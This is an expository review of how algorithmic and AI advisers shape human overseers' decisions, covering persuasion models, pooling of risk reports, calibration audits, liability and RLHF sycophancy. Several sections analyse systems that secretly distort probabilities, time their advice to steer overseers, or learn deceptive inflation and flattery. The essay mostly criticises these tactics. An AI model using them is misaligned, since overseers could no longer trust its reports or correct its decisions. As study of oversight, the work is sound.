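An adviser that learns from the decisions its reports lead to may behave differently from a rational one. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the rational adviser with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, which tries out messages and repeats those that earn a reward. The paper shows that if the adviser's and reader's preferences differ, the algorithm never settles on fixed meanings for its messages. In simulations with an adviser that favored higher actions, the algorithm did not distinguish among states above a cutoff and kept inflating its reports below it. The reports remained informative, and both sides did better than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. But the model assumes that the reader always knows the algorithm's current reporting policy, and a doctor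 who relies on what "3%" meant last year could be badly misled.

### Fixing the reporting rule in advance

An adviser can gain credibility by committing to a reporting rule before seeing any cases. Models of *Bayesian persuasion* assume that the decision maker knows this rule and that the adviser cannot depart from it. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) identifies this ability to commit as the fundamental difference between Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk.

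*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so full disclosure would lead to 30 convictions. Suppose the prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that produces an incriminating report on all 30 guilty defendants and on 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating report then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 defendants. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation but still cannot do better than to convict on an incriminating report. As Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, Bayes's law requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the true rate of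 30%, so the prosecutor can choose how to spread them around that average.

A system serving the public can use the same method to discourage action. Suppose it openly merges the 1% and 5% cases into one group and reports a risk of 2.3%. An overseer at 39 to 1, who would have acted on the 5% cases, now acts on none of the group, and the public's cost falls from 409 to 259. But an overseer at 49 to 1 acts on all 900 cases in the group and on the 100 at 30%, which is as bad for the public as having no system.

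A more careful rule works for both. The system can merge all 600 1% cases with 200 randomly chosen 5% cases and report the other 100 exactly. The merged group has 16 positives among 800 cases, or 2%. An overseer who weighs the two errors at 49 to 1 is then indifferent, and these models usually assume that an indifferent overseer does what the adviser prefers.

| Reporting rule | Public cost, overseer at 39 to 1 | Public cost, overseer at 49 to 1 | Overseer's own cost at 49 to 1 |
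|---|---|---|---|
| Report exact probabilities | 409 | 409 | 649 |
| Secretly report 5% as 1.5% | 259 | 259 | 1,099 |
| Openly pool all 1% and 5% cases | 259 | 949 | 949 |
| Openly pool the 1% cases with 200 of the 5% cases | 309 | 309 | 949 |

Partial pooling lowers the public's cost by 100 units by eliminating the entire gain that the overseer at 49 to 1 got from the system. This overseer's own cost is 949, the same as for acting on everyone without any reports. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains that open persuasion cannot leave a decision maker who has correct beliefs worse off than they would be without reports, because they can always ignore the message. Still, an overseer who gains nothing from a system has little reason to keep it. Partial pooling also leads to different care for identical patients, since a lottery determines which of the patients at 5% the overseer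 will treat.

The rule is also sensitive to small errors in estimating the overseer's ratio. If the ratio were 50 to 1 instead of 49 to 1, the overseer would act on the whole merged group and the public's cost would jump to 949. Robertson finds a similar weakness in a version of the courtroom example with a loss-averse judge, where persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates the judge's loss aversion. A designer can leave a margin for error by merging fewer cases. Merging only 100 of the 5% cases would reduce the public's cost by 50 units instead of 100, but it would still work if the overseer's ratio were 60 to 1.

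### Calibration checks in place of a promise

Human advisers can rarely commit to a reporting rule. Commitment is more plausible for software, because a hospital can test a fixed version of it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues nevertheless treat language models' advice as cheap talk, because the models give it after seeing the case and cannot commit to a rule that outsiders have verified.

Regular checks against outcomes can partly replace commitment. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an adviser whose forecasts must pass a calibration test on past cases. They prove that in the long run the adviser can merge truthful forecasts into averages but cannot otherwise distort them. A calibration test would therefore catch a system that reports 5% as 1.5%, but would pass one that reports 2.3% for the pooled group. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*,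 replace the strict test with a penalty for miscalibration. If the penalty is high enough, the adviser can do as well as one who can commit, but if it is low, the audience responds less to the forecasts.

Allowing even a small error in the reports can matter a great deal. If the system reported the pooled group as 1.9% instead of 2.3%, an overseer at 49 to 1 would leave all 900 cases alone, and the public's cost would be 259 instead of 949. An inspector would expect about 17 positives in the group and find 21, a difference that could easily be chance. The inspector would need roughly ten batches of this size to establish that the reports were too low. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) examines how a designer with its own aims would best use a small permitted calibration error. When many cases lie just above an overseer's threshold, such an error can benefit the designer far more than its size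 suggests.

### When the overseer's beliefs are biased

Pooling can also help an overseer who has the right costs but misreads probabilities. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) models a well-meaning adviser who chooses how coarsely to report to someone with biased beliefs, such as a hospital informing a patient who tends to expect the worst. Coarse reports can lead to the best possible decisions only if their categories are both "safe," meaning that the reader takes the right action despite the bias, and "lossless," meaning that they don't merge cases that call for different actions.

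Suppose an overseer shares the public's threshold of 10% but reacts to every risk as if it were three times as high. The overseer treats a 5% case as 15% and acts on it needlessly. If the 1% and 5% cases are instead reported as one category with an average risk of 2.3%, the overseer treats that risk as about 7% and correctly doesn't act. The public loses nothing from this pooling, because both kinds of case call for the same decision. But if the overseer multiplied every risk by five, the pooled risk would seem like almost 12%, and the overseer would act needlessly on every case in the category.

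Braghieri also proves that biased beliefs are hardest to correct this way in the decisions where accurate information is most valuable, which limits the method's usefulness to overseers. Dreyfuss and Hoong have studied whether real readers respond to pooled reports as the model assumes, using experiments with coarsened AI advice.

### Advice that changes the overseer's costs

The models above take the overseer's costs as given. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that advice can change them. A doctor who skips a test and misses a disease has more to explain if the software had recommended the test. In their model, the overseer and the public agree on the basic costs, but the overseer pays an extra personal penalty, *D*, for a miss that goes against advice to act. The overseer's threshold after such advice is

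*F* / (*F* + *M* + *D*).

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, a penalty of 15 lowers the threshold from 10% to 1 / (1 + 9 + 15), or 4%. The overseer would ordinarily leave a 5% case alone, but now acts on it if the system recommends it. They behave like someone who considers a miss 24 times as costly as a false alarm, even though their concern for patients hasn't changed.

A needless action taken against advice could also carry a penalty. If that penalty were also 15, advice not to act would raise the threshold to 16/25, or 64%. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in practice because needless precautions draw less blame. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that loss aversion can make advice shift the threshold even without a threat of punishment. If people treat the recommendation as their reference point and feel losses relative to it twice as strongly as gains,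 advice to act lowers the threshold from 10% to about 5%. They cite Albright (2023), which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

The penalty leads overseers to follow advice even when they have good private reasons not to. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make a recommendation worse than no recommendation, which is impossible in the same model without the penalty. They propose that the system issue fewer recommendations to act if overseers find those hard to reject. Their proof covers small penalties under some regularity conditions. A related proposal is to let the system answer "don't know" when it is unsure, so overseers can use their own information without going against advice.

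The gains from these remedies can be modest. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main example, the doctor and the system each see a separate clue, scored from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely. The disease is present whenever the two scores total at least 1. A system deciding alone would act if its score exceeded 0.1, but as an adviser it does best to recommend acting only above 0.5, because that cutoff gives the doctor the most information. With costs of 1 and 9 and a penalty of 15, the best cutoff rises to 0.51, and the adjustment reduces the expected loss by less than 0.1%.

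Adding "don't know" helps much more, cutting the expected loss in this example by about a third, from 0.229 to 0.152. It would also cut the loss by a third without the penalty, from 0.225 to 0.150, so nearly all of the benefit comes from having a third message, which gives the doctor more information about the system's clue. If the system reported its score, the doctor could add the two numbers and make no errors.

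McLaughlin and Spiess reach a similar conclusion about systems that already display a probability. In their model, adding an explicit recommendation only distorts the decision. But a high score can also act as an implicit recommendation. When it does, they suggest withholding scores close to the action threshold, which are little help in deciding what to do but can still make one choice harder to defend. If scores didn't have that effect, withholding them would only remove information. The result also depends on how overseers interpret a missing score, since some may take it as a sign of unusually high risk.

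### Reporting exactly and changing the overseer's incentives

The remaining policy is to report exact probabilities and change the consequences the overseer faces. Suppose 9 of the 49 units that a miss costs the overseer reflect harm to the public, and the other 40 reflect lawsuits and career damage. If a hospital removed only 31 of those 40, the ratio would fall to 18 to 1 and the threshold would rise to 5.3%, so the overseer would leave the 5% cases alone. The public's cost would fall to 259, and the overseer's own cost would fall from 649 to 448. Unlike the other policies, this one benefits both sides and gives every reader accurate numbers.

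McLaughlin and Spiess note that pressure to follow recommendations may improve decisions when the overseer's underlying costs already differ from the designer's. Suppose an overseer considers a missed problem 49 times as bad as a needless action, and so acts whenever the probability of a problem is above 2%. The system reports 5% and recommends not acting. If a needless action counts as 1 unit, a personal penalty of 1.6 more units for taking one against the advice would raise the overseer's threshold to slightly over 5%, and the overseer would follow the recommendation. An institution could create such a penalty by auditing the cases in which overseers act against advice, but this would also discourage overseers who had a good reason to act that the system didn't know about.

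People's responses to a change in incentives are hard to predict. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines tennis umpires whose calls an algorithm can review and overturn. The study argues that accurate review can shift the umpire's own threshold and replace one type of error with another, because a mistake can still hurt the person who made it after it is overturned. The evidence is consistent with such a shift but cannot separate a reaction to the algorithm from a reaction to any kind of review. Hospitals also have limited control over the largest penalties, since they cannot stop a patient from suing.

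When liability is shared, the company that provides the system may also have its own reasons to shape the advice. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a company and an overseer who split the cost of errors. The overseer can pay for a closer look at a case before deciding. Yang finds that the company does best by designing its advice to trigger or prevent these reviews, which can mean giving the same advice for cases that call for opposite decisions. The overseer and the algorithm together can then do worse than the better of the two would alone, even if everyone is fully rational.

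For example, suppose the doctor in the 1,000 cases shares the public's 9-to-1 ratio and bears 80% of the cost of errors, while the company bears the rest. Reviewing a case always reveals the truth but costs the doctor 0.6 units. With exact reports, the doctor reviews no cases, because deciding without a review has an expected cost to the doctor of at most 0.56 per case. The total cost is 259. If the company instead merges the 5% and 30% cases into one group reported at 11%, that expected cost rises to 0.71 for each case in the group, and the doctor reviews all 400 of them. This eliminates 205 units of error cost but costs the doctor 240 units of effort, so the total rises to 294. The company is better off because it bears a share of the error cost and none of the review cost.

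Yang concludes that shifting liability toward the decision maker reduces these distortions because the company then has less reason to manipulate the advice. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with relieving overseers of blame if the overseer is liable for both kinds of error in proportion to the harm. If the extra liability covered only misses, it might make the company more honest but also make the overseer even more inclined to act.

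### An adviser trained on its overseer's decisions

A system can also learn to steer an overseer by choosing when to give advice, without reporting any false numbers. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) presents an adviser called TeamRules that learns where a particular expert makes mistakes and how readily that expert accepts correction. It contradicts the expert only when it predicts that this will improve the final decision, and otherwise gives no advice.

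In one test, the researchers paired the system with a simulated heart specialist and counted a missed diagnosis as three times as bad as a false one. The specialist recognized the disease in only 60% of the younger patients who had it, but was right about 95% of other patients. They assumed that the specialist would be 1.5 times as likely as usual to accept advice to add a diagnosis, and half as likely to accept advice to withdraw one.

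TeamRules learned to advise "almost exclusively" in favor of diagnosis. It prevented 70% of the specialist's misses, compared with 26% for a conventional adviser that advised on every patient without accounting for the specialist's habits. On a scale where a false diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, TeamRules reduced the average loss per patient by 0.122, compared with 0.002 for the conventional adviser. But it also led the specialist to make 17.6% more errors in total, almost all of them diagnoses of heart disease in healthy people. Among older patients, whom the specialist already diagnosed well, its advice did slightly more harm than good.

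If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, more errors in total can be acceptable in exchange for fewer misses. The simulation cannot separate the effect of this ratio on the one-sided advice from the effect of the specialist's assumed readiness to accept it, because both pushed the advice in the same direction. The second effect is more worrying because a specialist may welcome advice to diagnose out of fear of lawsuits, and a system rewarded for changing decisions would then learn to give that advice because the fear makes the specialist likely to follow it.

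Selective advice is also harder to detect than false numbers. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a company that runs studies in private and shows a regulator only the results it chooses. Under a condition the paper identifies, the company can influence the regulator as effectively as if it had committed to the best possible reporting rule, even though the regulator knows the company may be hiding results. An inspector who checks only the advice a system gave would have the same difficulty, so the inspector would also need a record of the cases in which the system gave none.

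### The argument over covert correction

The argument for secretly correcting an overseer is that it benefits the people affected by the decisions. In the 1,000 cases, reporting 5% as 1.5% spares 285 people a needless intervention but causes 15 misses, which is a net benefit at the public's ratio. The overseer's extra caution comes from fear of blame and does nothing for those 285 people. The designer can also predict that honest reporting will leave the public 150 units worse off than the altered report would.

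The main objection is that the system has taken over the decision. Any overseer with a threshold between 1.5% and 5% would have acted on those 300 cases if they had known the true risk, but under the secret policy none of them do. The system's cost ratio determines the outcome, but the overseer will have to answer for the 15 additional misses. If an institution appointed the overseer to catch the system's mistakes, it has lost that protection without knowing it.

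The system may also be wrong about what the public wants. Suppose the right ratio were 32 to 1, as in NICE's rules for cancer referral, instead of 9 to 1. The cost to the public would then be 547 with honest reports and 742 with the secret correction. Nobody can challenge a ratio that a system applies in secret, and the false probabilities would hide the evidence of the mistake.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) cites earlier models in which a decision maker can gain from not knowing which way a particular adviser leans, because advisers with different biases then send the same messages. These results offer little support for covert correction, because the decision maker benefits in those models, whereas covert correction in the 1,000 cases raises the overseer's cost by 450 units.

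Open pooling avoids the deception, but other objections remain. The overseer knows that the "low" group includes 5% cases and would like to know which ones they are. If the system identifies them, the overseer will act on them and the pooling will achieve nothing. The policy therefore works only if somebody with authority over the overseer has decided to withhold the exact numbers. A hospital board or a regulator could make that decision publicly and take responsibility for the additional misses. A developer has a much weaker claim to build the same rule into a product without their agreement, even if the manual describes it.

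## Models of advisers rewarded for agreement

The advisers in the previous section distorted their reports because they wanted a different decision. An adviser that doesn't care about the decision may still distort its reports if the person judging its work cannot see the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced the habit of agreeing with the boss to ordinary performance pay.

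Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number, *X*, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can produce an estimate, *S*, which becomes more accurate with effort. The boss also has a rougher estimate, *B*. If nobody will ever learn more about *X*, the boss can reward effort only by paying the employee for coming close to *B*.

This does no harm as long as the employee has no separate information about *B*. If the boss's errors average out to zero, the employee's best guess at *B* is also the best guess at *X*, so the employee does best by working honestly. It does harm when the employee can pick up hints about the boss's opinion. If the work suggests 5 and the hints suggest that the boss thinks 30, the best guess at *B* lies in between, and it moves closer to 30 as the hints become more reliable. The employee reports that number,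 so the boss receives a mixture of the evidence and the boss's own opinion. The employee also puts effort into studying the boss that could have gone into studying *X*.

Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay. An employee whose pay doesn't depend on agreement has no reason to slant the report toward the boss's view, but also has less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that optimally designed contracts avoid this tradeoff by producing both effort and honest reports. Designing such a contract presumably requires knowing what the boss and the employee can each observe, and AI developers seldom know what the people who rate their systems can observe.

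In Prendergast's model, the boss should hide *B* until the last moment, but Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One possible reason it gives is that these bosses are themselves judged by their own bosses on whether their subordinates agree with them. An AI system's overseer can be in the same position. The inspector in the 1,000-case example approved of every action that the system's figures supported, so an overseer who fears blame gains from a system that can tailor its figures to support the chosen action.

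### How little weight on agreement it takes

The following numbers are an illustration. A system believes that the probability of a condition is 5%, and its overseer leans toward 30%. The lean may be a sincere belief or a wish for a number that would justify acting. The system's penalty gives weight *w* to the squared distance between its report *r* and the overseer's 30%, and weight 1 − *w* to the squared error against the actual outcome. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on *r*, the expected penalty is

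(1 − *w*)(*r* − 0.05)² + *w*(*r* − 0.30)².

This is lowest when the system reports *r* = 0.05 + 0.25*w*. With *w* = 0.2, it reports 10%, which is the public's action threshold, and the inspector no longer has grounds to object.

If the overseer's lean is always 30% and *w* never changes, the distortion is reversible. With *w* = 0.2, beliefs of 1%, 5% and 30% become reports of 6.8%, 10% and 30%. The order stays the same, so engineers with enough outcomes can recalibrate the reports. They can't do this if the lean varies from case to case and nobody records it. A report of 10% could then come from a belief of 5% and a lean of 30%, or from a belief of 12% and a lean of 2%.

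### Advisers who want to look competent

Advisers can benefit from agreeing with their audience even when nobody sets out to reward agreement. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modeled news outlets that want a reputation for accuracy. Readers who are unsure of an outlet's quality will reasonably think better of it when its reports fit what they already believe, so outlets slant their reports toward those beliefs.

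In a simplified example with invented numbers, an overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. The overseer also thinks the tracking system is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or ordinary, meaning right 70% of the time. If the overseer takes its reports as honest, a report of "hostile" raises the probability that the system is excellent from 50% to 56%, while a report of "not hostile" lowers it to 34%. The overseer has made no error in reasoning, yet a system rewarded for being trusted should report "hostile" even if it assigns a 95% probability to the aircraft being an airliner.

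Checking reports against the truth weakens this incentive. A correct report would raise the probability that the system is excellent to 59%, and a wrong one would lower it to zero. The system in this example does better by being honest once someone checks a random sample of about 29% of reports.

But checking an expert's reports against outcomes does not always make the expert honest. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert whose audience always learns the outcome and uses it to judge the expert's ability. In the simplest version of their model, the expert receives a yes-or-no clue, doesn't know their own ability, and reports "present" or "absent." If such clues are right a fraction *a* of the time on average, the expert reports the clue honestly only when the probability of "present" before seeing it is between 1 − *a* and *a*. Outside that range, the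 expert is more likely to be right by repeating what everyone already expected.

Of the 1,000 cases, 5.1% are positive, so if an expert's clues are right 80% of the time, a positive clue raises the probability of a positive case to about 18%. That is well above the public's threshold, so the overseer ought to hear about it. But in the model the expert says "absent" whatever the clue, because "absent" still has an 82% chance of being right. The expert would report honestly only if the clues were right at least 94.9% of the time.

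In this example, the expert raises fewer alarms out of concern for reputation, even though the overseer wants them. The expert leans toward the outcome the overseer considers likely, and an overseer may dread a miss while knowing that the condition is rare. This kind of expert leans toward raising the alarm only when the overseer expects the condition.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when clues vary in strength, complete honesty is almost never stable. Experts tend to moderate their reports because an extreme forecast looks like it came from a poor clue. An earlier version of their work, *Professional Advice* (1999), concludes that the expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory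 predicts.

The bias can also reverse. Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate to seem more able, because better experts hold more extreme beliefs. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe people who defy instructions to seem talented. Letting experts state a probability and judging it with a proper scoring rule avoids both problems.

### What raters teach a model when they cannot see the outcome

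Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted reward. The usual theory assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(β[*G*(A) − *G*(B)]),

where *G* is the true value of an answer, β measures how consistently the rater chooses the better one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. With enough comparisons, a developer can recover *G* up to a constant.

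*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who see only part of what happened. They compare answers by how good they expect each one to be, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. If the developer still uses the standard method, the reward model learns how good the answers look to the raters, and training favors whatever looks best.

The same reasoning applies to probability reports. Imagine a rater who wants accurate forecasts, believes the risk is 30% and never learns the outcome. This rater expects a report of 5% to incur a squared-error penalty of 0.27 and a report of 30% to incur 0.21, so the report of 30% looks better. If the true risk is 5%, the actual expected penalties are 0.05 and 0.11. The rater isn't asking for flattery, but a system trained on these ratings will learn to report 30%. (This assumes that the report doesn't change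 the rater's mind.)

The weight *w* in the earlier formula can be read as the fraction of raters who don't know the outcome. Suppose these raters are chosen at random, and all raters score each report by its expected squared error. If the system can't tell which raters know the outcome, its best report is again 5 + 25*w* percent. When one rater in five doesn't know, the best report is 10% instead of 5%.

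Lang and colleagues prove that when the facts fully determine what raters see, a policy that looks best to raters but is not actually best must show at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means making raters overestimate the result more than they would under the best policy, as when a software assistant hides error messages so that a failed installation looks free of errors. *Overjustification* means giving up real value to keep raters from underestimating the result. The system that reports 30% commits this fault, because an honest 5% would look worse to the rater than it is.

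Developers could try to account for what raters believe. In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three, once by luck. In the fourth, the raters' choices fitted several explanations of what they wanted equally well. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of raters who praised a robot hand because it seemed to be grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could treat the praise as praise for grasping. Similarly, a developer who knew that a rater believes a risk is 30% could infer that the rater values accuracy, but not that the true risk is 5%.

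*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how training magnifies sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the listener believes or wants to hear. In the simplest case, all answers that endorse a user's false belief earn the same reward, and correcting the belief earns less. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2.7, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterward, but one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 3% of the time. Training therefore shifts a model less when it is confident in the facts, but a system estimating an uncertain risk often lacks that confidence.

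A reward model can favor correction on average even when raters choose agreement more often than not. If the model can fit their choices exactly, it favors agreement on average only when the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one are positive. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, all equally common. The strong preference for correction in the tenth outweighs the weak preference for agreement in the other nine, so the reward favors correction on average.

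Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires knowing that the belief is false, and nobody knows this when the outcome is hidden.

### When the pull toward the overseer disappears

The distortion in the 5 + 25*w* formula disappears when *w* is zero, that is, when the system's reward depends only on outcomes, through a proper scoring rule. The outcomes can arrive late, as long as the developer has them before assigning the reward.

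Hiding the overseer's opinion from the system helps only under narrower conditions. This works in Prendergast's model because the boss's errors average out to zero. If most overseers lean the same way, a system can learn the shared lean from their ratings without seeing any individual opinion. For example, a system trained on ratings from doctors who all fear missing cancers can predict, without being told, that the next doctor will share that fear.

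Developers can also use raters who don't know what the overseer thinks. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, since they may reward answers that match their own mistakes. Independent raters would weaken this effect, but they would not remove it if they shared the overseer's leaning, or if the prompt revealed that leaning and the raters preferred supportive answers.

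### When acting hides the outcome

Outcomes are the most reliable remedy, but protective action often prevents anyone from observing them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A released defendant may appear for trial, fail to appear or commit another crime. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns which would have happened. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. The released defendants aren't a fair sample of all defendants, because the judge may have noticed something that the records omit. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors makes both predictions and evaluations misleading.

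If acting on a case hides its outcome, an inspector of the 1,000 cases sees outcomes only for the 600 at 1%, because the overseer doesn't act on those. The system could report 30% for all the other 400 and still pass a calibration test on every available outcome.

Training can make this worse when the reports determine which outcomes become visible. Suppose the developer penalizes squared error but counts hidden outcomes as zero error. An honest report of 1% then has a small expected penalty, while a report of 3% has none, because the overseer acts and nobody finds out whether the report was right. A system that learned this would report at least 3% for every case, so the overseer would always act and the system's recorded error would be zero. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) finds a related effect in a model of human experts. If the principal may cancel a reform and so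 never learn whether it would have worked, less informed experts recommend the reform more often.

Some protective steps reveal the outcome. A biopsy shows whether a patient has cancer, so uncertainty remains about the patients who weren't biopsied. A lender, by contrast, learns whether applicants would repay only if it takes the risk of lending to them. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model's score determines who is accepted and therefore whose outcome the lender sees.

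Filling in missing outcomes with human judgment can bring back the original problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery when treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes doctors can observe. For the uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. A system rewarded for matching such guesses is in the position of Prendergast's employee. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another method, which assumes a bad outcome whenever several decision makers consistently reject a case. If they all reject it out of the same fear of blame, the method still records a bad outcome, even if the case would have turned out well.

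Disagreement among overseers is more useful. If courts assign similar defendants to judges at random, a lenient judge's releases show what might have happened to some of the people stricter judges detained. The study uses such differences to learn from incomplete records, but they can't help with cases that every overseer would act on.

For those cases, an institution would have to withhold action from a random sample. If it did so for 30 of the 300 cases at 5%, it would expect one or two positives, compared with nine if a report of 30% were true. Withholding action would add an expected 1.5 misses and avoid 28.5 false alarms, so the public would gain a net 15 units. The overseer, who counts a miss as 49 false alarms, would lose a net 45 units and would have good reason to refuse.

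## Laboratory experiments on showing uncertainty

In the models so far, the overseer understands a reported probability, compares it with an action threshold and acts on the result. Psychologists have tested these steps separately, mostly with students and online volunteers.

### How far people shift their thresholds

Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, showed people striped patterns tilted slightly left or right and asked which way each one leaned. Between sessions they changed how often each tilt appeared and how many points a correct "left" or "right" earned. A participant who wants the most points should answer "right" when

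ln(likelihood ratio) > ln(*P*(left) / *P*(right)) + ln(*V*(left) / *V*(right)).

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the image favors a right tilt, *P* is the base rate of each tilt, and *V* is the number of points for a correct answer. This rule is another form of the action threshold. If a correct "right" earns nine times as many points as a correct "left," the participant should answer "right" whenever the probability of a right tilt is above 10%.

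People usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Locke and colleagues describe the shortfall by multiplying each term on the right-hand side by a number between 0 and 1. They note that most earlier experiments found a larger shortfall for payoffs than for base rates. Ackermann and Landy, in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, varied both in a visual detection task and found the same shortfall. So did *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, with about 200 people in each condition. One explanation is that people dislike giving an answer that is probably wrong, even when it earns more points on average. Another is that the last part of the shift adds very few points, so they have little reason to make it.

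Suppose an overseer handles the base rate correctly but gives the payoff term half its proper weight. Halving the logarithm of a ratio is the same as taking the ratio's square root, so an overseer with a cost ratio of 49 to 1 behaves as if it were 7 to 1. The threshold for acting rises from 2% to 12.5%, which offsets some of this overseer's excessive caution. In the 1,000 cases, the overseer stops acting on the 5% cases, and the public's cost falls from 409 to 259. But an overseer who shares the public's ratio of 9 to 1 behaves as if it were 3 to 1, and becomes too slow to act, passing over every case between 10% and 25%.

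The factor of one half is an illustration, and real overseers may not behave this way. The participants played for points or small payments. An officer who expects a miss to end his career might shift the threshold by the full amount or more.

Locke and colleagues also asked participants, after each answer, whether their confidence in it was high or low. Payoffs should affect the answer but not the confidence, because a tumor is no more likely to be present when missing it would do more harm. No participant consistently followed this rule. Some ignored both base rates and payoffs when judging their confidence, and others were more confident in whichever answer paid better. Participants earned nothing for accurate confidence ratings, so they may not have tried hard to give them. Still, an overseer's stated confidence may already reflect how much worse one error is for the overseer than the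 other, which is a problem for systems that adjust their scores to that confidence.

### Graded alarms

The designer of a simple alarm chooses a single threshold. Designers who fear misses set it low, so most alarms are false and operators begin to ignore them. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood alarm displays*, tested alarms that show the operator how likely a real problem is. Participants performed a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for a signal. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and the likelihood displays helped participants divide their attention between them without necessarily demanding more of it.

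In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) compared displays with different numbers of levels. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 master's students ordered supplies while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30% of which were faulty. When the system raised an alert, the student had five seconds to decide, without inspecting the container, whether to repair it. Students lost two points for each needless repair and each missed fault. The three systems detected faults equally well and gave the same 68 alerts, but divided the alerts differently. The researchers told the students how often each kind of alert was correct.

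| Display | Alert | Alerts | Share that were real faults | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Alarm and one warning | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Alarm and two warnings | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with one warning level than with none, and fewer still with two, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. Neither the number of misses nor performance on the ordering task differed significantly. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, people responded to about 70% of alarms when the display didn't separate alarms from warnings, but to 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings when it did.

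Wiczorek and colleagues note that the students may have treated yellow like green. In that case, a single alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well as four levels. An experiment with student pilots, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from three levels over two when the pilots monitored air traffic during a tracking task. Pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but missed conflicts appeared to do more harm than false alerts. A setting with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy.

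Because the chemical plant experiment penalized misses and false alarms equally, the best threshold was 50%, and students were right to ignore yellow alerts. Repairing all 34 yellow containers in the four-level display would have caught about six faults and meant about 28 needless repairs. That is a bad result under the experiment's scoring but a good one if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio the best threshold is 10%, so a rational operator would act on every alert in the table, even those at 18%, and would have no use for the grades. A graded alarm for such an overseer needs a boundary near 10%. People who learn to regard yellow as "probably fine" may also carry the habit into settings where it is wrong.

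### Numbers, colors, words and ranges

Most experiments on showing an AI's uncertainty reward correct answers and treat misses and false alarms alike. Participants typically earn a few dollars, and nobody blames them for a mistake. These experiments can show whether people understand a display, but not how an overseer who fears one kind of error would use it.

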